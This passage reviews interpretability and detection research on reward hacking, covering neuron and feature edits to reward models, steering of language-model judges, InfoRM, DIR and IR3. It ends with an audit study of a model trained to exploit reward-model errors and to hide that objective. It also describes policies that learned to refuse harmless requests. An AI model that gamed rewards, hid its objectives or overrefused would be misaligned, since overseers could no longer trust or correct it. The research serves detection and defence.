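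Another test suggests that much of the FsfairX result may be due to chance. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment, leaving one property unedited each time. When they left the 100 neurons for exclamation marks unedited, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 39.5% with the full edit to 37.1%, below the 37.8% of the unedited reward model. Either these 100 neurons produced the entire gain, or training runs differ by a couple of points for unrelated reasons. The second explanation seems more likely, since the full edit did not reduce the preference for exclamation marks.

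### What else a correlated neuron may carry

Shinoda and colleagues chose neurons whose activations correlate with a property, but such neurons may carry other information too. A neuron with a rank correlation of 0.7 with length shares only about half of its variation with length (0.7² = 0.49). The rest could reflect how well the answer covers the question, and replacing the neuron's activation with a constant median removes that information as well.

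The part that does track length may also be useful, since longer answers are sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) that tested two corrections during training, balancing the data by length and giving length a separate output. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but overall accuracy fell, and failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Silencing neurons would run the same risk if it removed all information about length.

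A better benchmark score doesn't show that the silenced neurons caused the original errors either. A small disturbance anywhere in the network will reverse some near-ties like the one about autumn leaves, and some of those reversals will be corrections. Shinoda and colleagues compare their edit with other length corrections but report no run with randomly chosen neurons silenced. A good control would silence the same number of neurons from the same layers, with similar variation in activation but little correlation with the five properties. It would also need the same search over k, because the best of 100 attempts can look good on the validation examples by luck.

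The layers matter for this control because the selected neurons are in the early layers in most cases. Those for length are mainly in the query projections, the part of an attention sublayer that helps determine which other tokens each token draws information from. Shinoda and colleagues infer that reward models pick up formatting by shallow processing. That fits the data, but a correlation in an early layer does not show that later layers use the information to set the score.

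### Averaging over a sparse feature

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, chose their units by comparing errors with other cases. They studied two process reward models for mathematics, Math-Shepherd and one from Qwen. A policy proposes candidates for the next step of a solution, the reward model scores them, and a search extends the few partial solutions that score best. In one example, the reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5.

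Song and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of each reward model, using about 190,000 solution steps. They labelled a step as hacked if it was mathematically wrong but had a high score, and put all other steps in a second group. For each feature j, they compared the average activations μ in the two groups:

t_j = (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ) / √(σ²₁ⱼ/n₁ + σ²₀ⱼ/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hacked and other steps, and σ² is the feature's variance within a group. They kept features with |t_j| above 4.

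To correct a score, they change the selected feature to a series of values, decode the altered features back into an internal state, and let the reward model finish its computation. They then average the resulting scores, weighting each value z by how often it occurs in the data:

R_CRA(x) = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Suppose a feature has the value 0 in 80% of steps, 2 in 15% and 4 in 5%, and a particular step would score 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 at these values. Its adjusted score is the weighted average, 0.48 + 0.1125 + 0.045 ≈ 0.64, whichever value the feature had originally. The score therefore falls by 0.26 if the feature's value was 4 and rises by 0.04 if it was 0. If the score depends linearly on the feature, as it does here, the average equals the score with the feature held at its mean. The method is then close to median replacement.

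Adjusting the scores produced more correct final answers in all twelve combinations of two reward models, three policies and two datasets. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. A narrower search gave similar gains. Song and colleagues report that 49.5% of all wrong answers involved reward hacking. If that share holds for MATH, it affected about 21% of the problems there, and the correction fixed roughly a seventh of them.

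Song and colleagues ran a random control. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps, while changing random features had almost no effect on either group. This is better evidence than Shinoda and colleagues provide, because it shows that the choice of features matters for the scores. However, Song and colleagues did not run this control for the accuracy of the final answers. Decoding also discards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and they do not report the search's accuracy when they reconstruct the states without changing any features.

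### Does the backdoor formula apply?

The formula comes from *backdoor adjustment*, a method for estimating a causal effect when a third variable influences both the cause and the outcome. For example, comparing patients who did and didn't take a drug is misleading if older patients take it more often and recover less often. The adjustment removes this distortion by calculating the recovery rate separately for each age group, then weighting the groups by their share of the population.

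This works only if the adjusted variable is not an effect of the cause being studied and, together with any other adjusted variables, blocks every remaining route by which a common cause could link the cause to the outcome. Each version of the cause must also occur at each value of the variable. In the drug example, some patients of every age must take the drug and some must not.

In Song and colleagues' diagram, X is the solution text, Y is the score, and Z is a stylistic property that influences both. They take Z to be a feature's activation, but the reward model computes that activation from the text, so it is an effect of X. Each text therefore has only one activation value, and the data never include the same text with a different one. Shinoda and colleagues' diagram fits better because it places the selected neurons on the path from text to score.

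Song and colleagues claim that the adjusted reward is unbiased, but the formula does not guarantee this. The edit may still improve the scores, depending on what the selected features represent, but several aspects of the selection are worrying. The second group mixes correct steps with wrong steps that had low scores. A feature that responds to difficult algebra could pass the test because difficult algebra produces more errors. The absolute value also admits features that are less active in hacked steps, and some of these may signal sound reasoning. With 5,000 steps in each group, a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations is enough for |t| = 4.

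The features may not be easy to interpret either. In the one layer for which Song and colleagues show the training process, about 3,600 features were active at a time, almost as many as the 4,096 numbers in the state they describe. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The appendix presents two solutions as reward hacking, one about a hyperbola and one about a cubic equation. As printed, both reach the correct answer, and neither contains the errors described in the text. These may be mistakes in preparing the figure, but the whole selection depends on recognising wrong steps correctly.

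### Steering the scores of language-model judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models prompted to rate answers from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. On 4,500 questions, this kind of note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 5.84 to 4.28. A note that the answer's author was a known extremist lowered it by 0.94 points. Human raters judged the answers equally good with and without such notes, so the drop is hard to justify as a sensible use of evidence.

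For each cue, Xu and colleagues took the answers whose rating had changed by at least 2 points and subtracted the judge's internal state without the cue from its state with the cue. These differences varied mostly within a small subspace. In layer 25 of Llama, one direction explained 39–47% of their variance and five explained 83–89%. They then chose a single direction v to represent the subspace and added α·v to the state in one layer, as Nadaf did with concept directions. A positive α should reproduce the bias on clean answers, and a negative α should remove it from answers with the cue. They measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points ratings must move to turn one distribution into another. The table shows how much of the distance between biased and original ratings the negative shift removed. For comparison, they also had a language model rewrite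 the answers to neutralise the cue.

| Cue | Steering, same answers as v | Steering, held-out answers | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims marked as unsupported | 62% | 54% | 11% |
| Unfavourable reviews | 61% | 51% | 9% |
| Marked as unreviewed AI output | 52% | 45% | 15% |

These effects are large, but the test is easy. It includes only answers that had lost at least 2 points, so almost any increase in the ratings would help. If the average loss was 3 points, adding 2 points to every rating would remove two thirds of the distance without access to the network. Steering also requires knowing which answers contain a cue, because it would inflate the ratings of clean ones. Matching the distribution does not restore each answer's own rating. After correction for unfavourable reviews, the rank correlation with the original ratings was only 0.67. When Xu and colleagues required at least 0.85,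 steering removed 38% of the distance for that cue.

Their controls are the most thorough of the three studies. Adding the direction for unfavourable reviews to clean answers shifted the ratings by 3.43 points, compared with 0.31 for random directions of the same length and 1.38 for directions from other cues. Across six tests, the fitted direction had roughly 6 to 11 times the effect of random ones, so the paper's summary, "an order of magnitude", is somewhat overstated.

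Directions from other cues had about 40–45% of the effect of the direction from the matching cue, which suggests that each direction combines something specific to its cue with something that lowers ratings generally. The selection makes such a mixture likely, because a judge that is about to write 4 instead of 6 will have a different last internal state whatever caused the lower rating. Xu and colleagues could separate the two parts by fitting another direction to answers that deserve different ratings and testing how much of the effect it reproduces. They claim only that their directions are sufficient to change the ratings, and leave open whether the judge normally uses them.

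### Would these methods find a rare fault?

None of the three studies compares rare inputs with common ones. Shinoda and colleagues chose common formatting properties in advance. Very few of their test pairs, perhaps only three, have a better answer with less bold text, so even bold text went largely untested in one direction. Song and colleagues started from real errors, but these make up half of all failures, so they are not rare. Xu and colleagues used their directions to predict lowered ratings on three benchmarks that were not used in the fitting, which tests new subjects with the same inserted cues.

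Like the rules for choosing features in SAFER and SparseRM, these selection rules would tend to miss units that matter only for rare inputs. A neuron that is active only on the longest 1% of answers might cause the reward model to overrate them, yet its rank correlation with length would be only about 0.17, so neurons that track ordinary differences in length would rank above it. Similarly, if a sparse feature is either on or off and never appears in the comparison group, its t value is roughly the square root of the number of hacked steps that contain it. It would need about 16 such steps to reach the threshold of 4, even if every step in which it was active was an error.

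## Can reward hacking be detected from activations once training has begun?

Deleting a direction or silencing a neuron only helps if researchers already know which fault they are looking for. Developers often don't know this during a training run, when the score may rise because the answers are improving or because the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of reward hacking in activations.

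Researchers have used a reward model's activations to detect some well-known hacks early, such as repetitive or overcautious answers. They have also traced hacks in policies that had finished training, but they had access to either labelled examples of the hack or training data that described it.

### Compressing the state before the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, insert a bottleneck between a reward model's final state and its score. An encoder turns the state into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each dimension of a latent vector. The reward model draws the latent vector at random from this distribution, and a small network computes the score from it. Training maximises

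log σ(r_c − r_r) − λ·(KL_c + KL_r)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. KL_c and KL_r are the divergences between the two answers' latent distributions and a standard normal distribution. A single dimension contributes

KL = ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If m is 0 and s is 1 for every text, the dimension adds no penalty and carries no information. With m = 2 and s = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore favors using a dimension only if doing so improves the reward model's preference predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

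To test the design, Miao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, flipping 25% of the labels in one version, and optimised a policy against each with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the reward model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even with flipped labels. Adding a KL penalty also helped the ordinary reward model, but penalties above 0.001 limited the policy's improvement, and no penalty they tested matched InfoRM. In this simulation, the bottleneck prevented measurable reward hacking without anyone specifying a hack in advance.

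### Outliers among the policy's answers

Researchers can also use the encoder to monitor a policy that is being trained against a different reward model. They encode the policy's answers from before reinforcement learning and again during training, then measure how far the new answers lie from the original ones. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, strayed from the request, or contained repetitive and meaningless text. Most of the answers labelled as hacked were far from the original answers in InfoRM's latent space. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal states did not reliably indicate hacking.

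The first measure, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the new answers into clusters. It multiplies the number of answers in each cluster, |C_i|, by the distance d_i from the cluster's centre to the nearest original answer:

CSI = Σ |C_i|·d_i

If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.1 and 10 form another at distance 5, the index is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster. In a PPO run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It was much lower when the policy trained against InfoRM. The index has no natural threshold because it grows with the number of answers. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that it reacts with some delay.

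The successor paper, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is a new answer's latent vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original answers. Suppose the original answers vary independently along two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. A new answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 has a distance of 0.5 if the difference is along the first dimension and 5 if it is along the second. The Euclidean distance is 0.5 in both cases. In the experiments, Euclidean distance didn't separate hacked answers from normal ones.

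If the original latent vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new answer's D² can be converted to a p-value. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, so it should be about 1% if the distribution of latent vectors hasn't changed. But Miao and colleagues first discard the most unusual original answers so that the rest fit a normal distribution better. This narrows the reference distribution, so more than 1% of harmless answers may have p-values below 0.01.

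The researchers tracked MOP while training policies built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. MOP was low at first and then rose sharply with an ordinary reward model, but stayed low throughout with InfoRM. MOP can be computed without labelled hacks, and a developer could stop a run when it starts to climb. However, the labels used to validate it cover only the kinds of hack that GPT-4 was told to look for.

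MOP tests each answer separately, so it is best at detecting answers unlike anything the original policy wrote. It could miss hacks that make every answer slightly longer or more flattering. In a latent space with 100 dimensions, moving every answer by one standard deviation along one dimension would raise MOP only from 1% to about 1.2%. Comparing the average latent vector before and after training would detect such a shift much more easily.

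### Penalising the outliers

The 2025 paper also subtracts the distance from the reward during policy training:

new reward = r(x, y) − γ·D(s)

This penalty discourages changes in how the reward model encodes the answer, so the policy can use different wording that produces a similar latent vector. A KL penalty would discourage such rewording because it penalizes changes in the probability of particular words.

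GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first-named method won and lost, and the rest were ties. "Ordinary + KL" is an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

| Base model | InfoRM vs ordinary + KL, helpfulness | InfoRM vs ordinary + KL, harmlessness | InfoRM + outlier penalty vs InfoRM + KL, helpfulness | InfoRM + outlier penalty vs InfoRM + KL, harmlessness |
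|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM and the outlier penalty won by wide margins. The harmlessness prompts matter more, because the policies trained against InfoRM alone still got worse on them late in training. On these prompts, for two of the four base models, InfoRM lost more comparisons than it won against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Replacing the KL penalty with the outlier penalty gave InfoRM a lead of only 4 to 6 points.

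Once the distance is part of the reward, training pushes the policy to keep it small, so a low MOP is no longer independent evidence that hacking has stopped. The case for the penalty therefore rests on GPT-4's judgements, which suggest that the penalty reduced the remaining hacking, though GPT-4 and InfoRM could both miss the same kinds of hacking. The penalty also applies to unusual answers that are better than the original ones. Its good results on helpfulness prompts suggest that this did little harm in these experiments, but it might do more in a longer run where the policy had more room to improve.

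### Removing a named bias while the reward model trains

InfoRM's bottleneck discards information that doesn't help predict people's choices. A response's length often does help and takes little information to encode, so a compressed state may well keep it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that nothing in InfoRM's objective constrains any particular bias. Their method, DIR, requires developers to name the bias before they train the reward model.

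DIR adds a small classifier to the reward model. The classifier receives the chosen answer's final state minus the rejected answer's, and it predicts an attribute of the pair, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns to predict the attribute, and then the reward model learns to predict preferences while making the classifier's job harder. For pair i, the penalty on the reward model is

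log q(b_i | H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | H_i)

where H_i is the difference between the states, b_i is the attribute, q is the probability that the classifier assigns to it, and j runs over all pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.1. If it can do no better than 0.5, the penalty is zero. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would encourage the reward model to encode the bias, but the accompanying text makes clear that this is a slip.) Because the classifier has two layers, it can also detect nonlinear traces of the attribute, which null-space projection could miss.

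In one experiment, Li and colleagues planted a bias towards bold text and lists in a reward model's training data. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a bold version of an answer was labelled better than the same answer in plain text, and in another 1.4%, a version with lists was labelled better. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. So few pairs were probably enough because little in the rest of the data counteracted the bias.

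DIR reduced the two preferences to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three parts of RewardBench and fell by 5.3 points on the fourth. These accuracy changes are hard to interpret, because simply removing the planted pairs lowered accuracy on all four parts, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. It is not obvious why removing 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, would lower accuracy so much. Accuracy may differ by several points between training runs for unrelated reasons.

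The effect on length was smaller. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested but still substantial. If the calculation pools answers to different prompts, part of the correlation may not reflect length bias.

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the training answers, more often the chosen ones, and then measured the reward models' accuracy with the phrase attached to rejected answers. In a typical setting, an ordinary reward model scored 82.6%, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. DIR beat InfoRM in eight of nine such settings. However, a fixed opening phrase is a much easier target than agreement with a user's false claim, and Fein and colleagues' deletions failed on the latter.

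Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against the length-corrected reward models. For the policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B, DIR raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2. About three quarters of this gain came from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average gain on the other eight was 0.9 points. Answers to open-ended prompts were about 10% shorter than the baseline's (679 tokens instead of 754) and won 54.3% of comparisons against it. DIR can thus reduce a hack that developers anticipate, but it doesn't detect hacks they haven't anticipated.

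### Recovering a reward from the trained policy

Developers who suspect that a trained policy hacks its reward may want to know what the training taught it to do. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from the policy's behaviour. Their method needs answers from the policy before and after reinforcement learning, but not the original reward model.

The method relies on the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If π₀ is the policy before training and π_E the policy afterwards, then

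π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that has become much more common must therefore have a high reward. Calculating R from this equation would require Z(x), which is a sum over all possible answers.

Beigi and colleagues avoid this sum by turning the problem into a classification task. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained policy with four from the original policy. A new network scores all five and learns to identify the trained policy's answer. The probability it assigns to answer i is

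P(i) = exp(R̂_i) / Σ exp(R̂_j)

where R̂ is the new network's score. If one answer scores 3 and the other four score 1, the probability for the first is about 65%.

The likelihood that answer i came from the trained policy and the other four from the original one is exp(R_i/β)/Z(x) times the product of all five answers' probabilities under π₀. Z(x) and the product are the same for every i, so they cancel when the five possibilities are compared. The network therefore learns the scaled reward R/β, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. This derivation assumes that training reached the optimum. Real training stops earlier, and the reconstructed reward will also reflect any side effects of training on the answers.

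Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on policies trained against five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Only one of the five reached 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives that figure as the minimum. About 90% of the answers in the top tenth by true reward, where hacks are most likely to be, were also in the top tenth by reconstructed reward. New policies trained on the reconstructed reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, so their answers were of nearly equal quality.

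### From flagged features to a repaired policy

The next step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the last internal state of the new network. The features thus describe the *reconstructed reward*, and IR3 never reads the policy's own activations. The autoencoder's loss is

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ·(w·h − w·ĥ)²

The second term penalises errors along the reward direction w, which ordinary sparse autoencoders can miss.

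To find the features behind a hack, Beigi and colleagues need a set of hacked answers, typically 100 to 500. They calculate each feature's average contribution to the reward on these answers, H̄, and compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its contributions on ordinary data:

H = (H̄ − μ)/σ

They flag a feature if H̄ is positive and H is above 2. Unlike the selection rules in SAFER and SparseRM, this one favours rare features. Suppose a feature adds 1 point whenever it is active, and it is active in one in 10,000 ordinary answers. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, so if it is active in 5% of the hacked answers, H is about 5. But if a feature adds 1 point in half of all ordinary answers, H can't exceed 1, even if the feature is active in every hacked answer. The rule can flag on-off features like these only if they are active in less than 20% of ordinary answers, so it suits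 hacks that involve unusual text better than those that exaggerate something common.

In the tests, the features flagged for overlong answers responded to padding, repetition and needless caveats. The features flagged for excessive caution responded to standard refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Beigi and colleagues used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked answers. The table compares the AUC of this total with the AUCs of the original reward score and a simple rule for each type of hack, such as one based on length.

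| Hack | Original score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation in a simulation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best on all three, but they had an advantage because the researchers had selected them using labelled examples of the same hack. A classifier trained directly on those examples would be a fairer comparison than a fixed rule. The researchers also claim over 90% precision in the abstract, but they don't include a precision figure in their detection results.

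Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into R_hack, the part from the flagged features, and R_clean, the remainder. They used these to retrain the policy in four ways. The first maximises R_clean alone, and the second maximises R_clean − η·R_hack, so that hacking lowers the reward. The third maximises R_clean while keeping the average R_hack below a limit. The fourth samples 16 answers per prompt from the hacked policy, picks the one with the highest R_clean − η·R_hack, and fine-tunes the policy on the chosen answers without reinforcement learning.

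In the results table, the gold score and the gap (the original reward model's score minus the gold score) come from the simulation. The next column shows how often an answer was both longer and worse than an alternative, and the last two show refusal rates.

| Method | Gold score | Gap | Longer and worse | Refused, harmless request | Refused, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
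| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Hacking penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Hacking limited | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Penalising the flagged features raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.38. The original reward model's score, calculated by adding the gap to the gold score, fell from 5.38 to 4.79, as one would expect if the policy had stopped exploiting that model. Refusals of harmless requests dropped by almost two thirds, without any drop in refusals of harmful ones.

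These are the largest reductions of any method discussed in this section, but IR3 works only after the hacking has happened and only for hacks that someone can already recognise. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The mitigation results also lack a control that penalises random features, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training. These measures also don't show whether the retrained policies had learned a different hack.

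### Auditing a policy for an unknown hack

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a model's reward hacking. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit reward-model errors and hide that it was doing so. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained.

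The first group invented 52 reward model errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even where chocolate doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. After that, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

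After this training, the model also exploited the five remaining errors more often, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. Without the synthetic documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour. For detection, this means a list of the hacks rewarded in training may not cover everything such a policy will do.

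The four teams had up to three days. To succeed, they had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself and list over 90% of the errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model encoded information about reward-model errors.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
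| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights, training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | not found in 14+ | not found in 70+ |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, which were about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million texts in the corpus. Team 1's only active researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features were active. One was a feature for reward-model biases, and the texts that activated it most strongly included the synthetic documents.

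Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted strange habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. They found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of topic, then examined features with similar directions. Through one of these, they found a few training examples that still contained the model's hidden reasoning. The examples helped them provoke more odd behaviour. When they gave the model a list of everything they had seen, the eighth most active feature was the one for reward-model biases.

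Team 3 found the documents without using sparse autoencoders. They wrote the beginning of a supposedly private note and had the model continue it hundreds of times. The continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team keywords to search for. Slightly earlier, they had found one of the synthetic documents by coincidence when they searched for a fictional person's name from the training data.

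The times are weak evidence that sparse autoencoders help. Teams 1 and 2 had the same tools but needed 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours. Anthropic had planned them as a single team and split it only after one researcher solved the task before most colleagues had started. In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues found that a semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query, retrieved the same documents when given the prompts that Teams 1 and 2 had used. For some other prompts, sparse autoencoders worked better. In this game, they mainly helped auditors get from a vague suspicion to relevant training texts without having to guess the right keywords.

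Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any single tool. Team 4 listed less than 15% of the behaviours, although asking the model about the Oxford study would have produced all 52 errors. This comparison is also confounded, because Team 4 was made up of different people, from outside Anthropic, who had neither the model's weights nor the data.

The three successful audits identified the hack but did not repair the model, because repair was not part of the task. They also benefited from documents that described every error. A policy that discovered a reward model's errors through trial and error would leave no such documents, and auditors would have to infer the errors from the policy's high-scoring answers.
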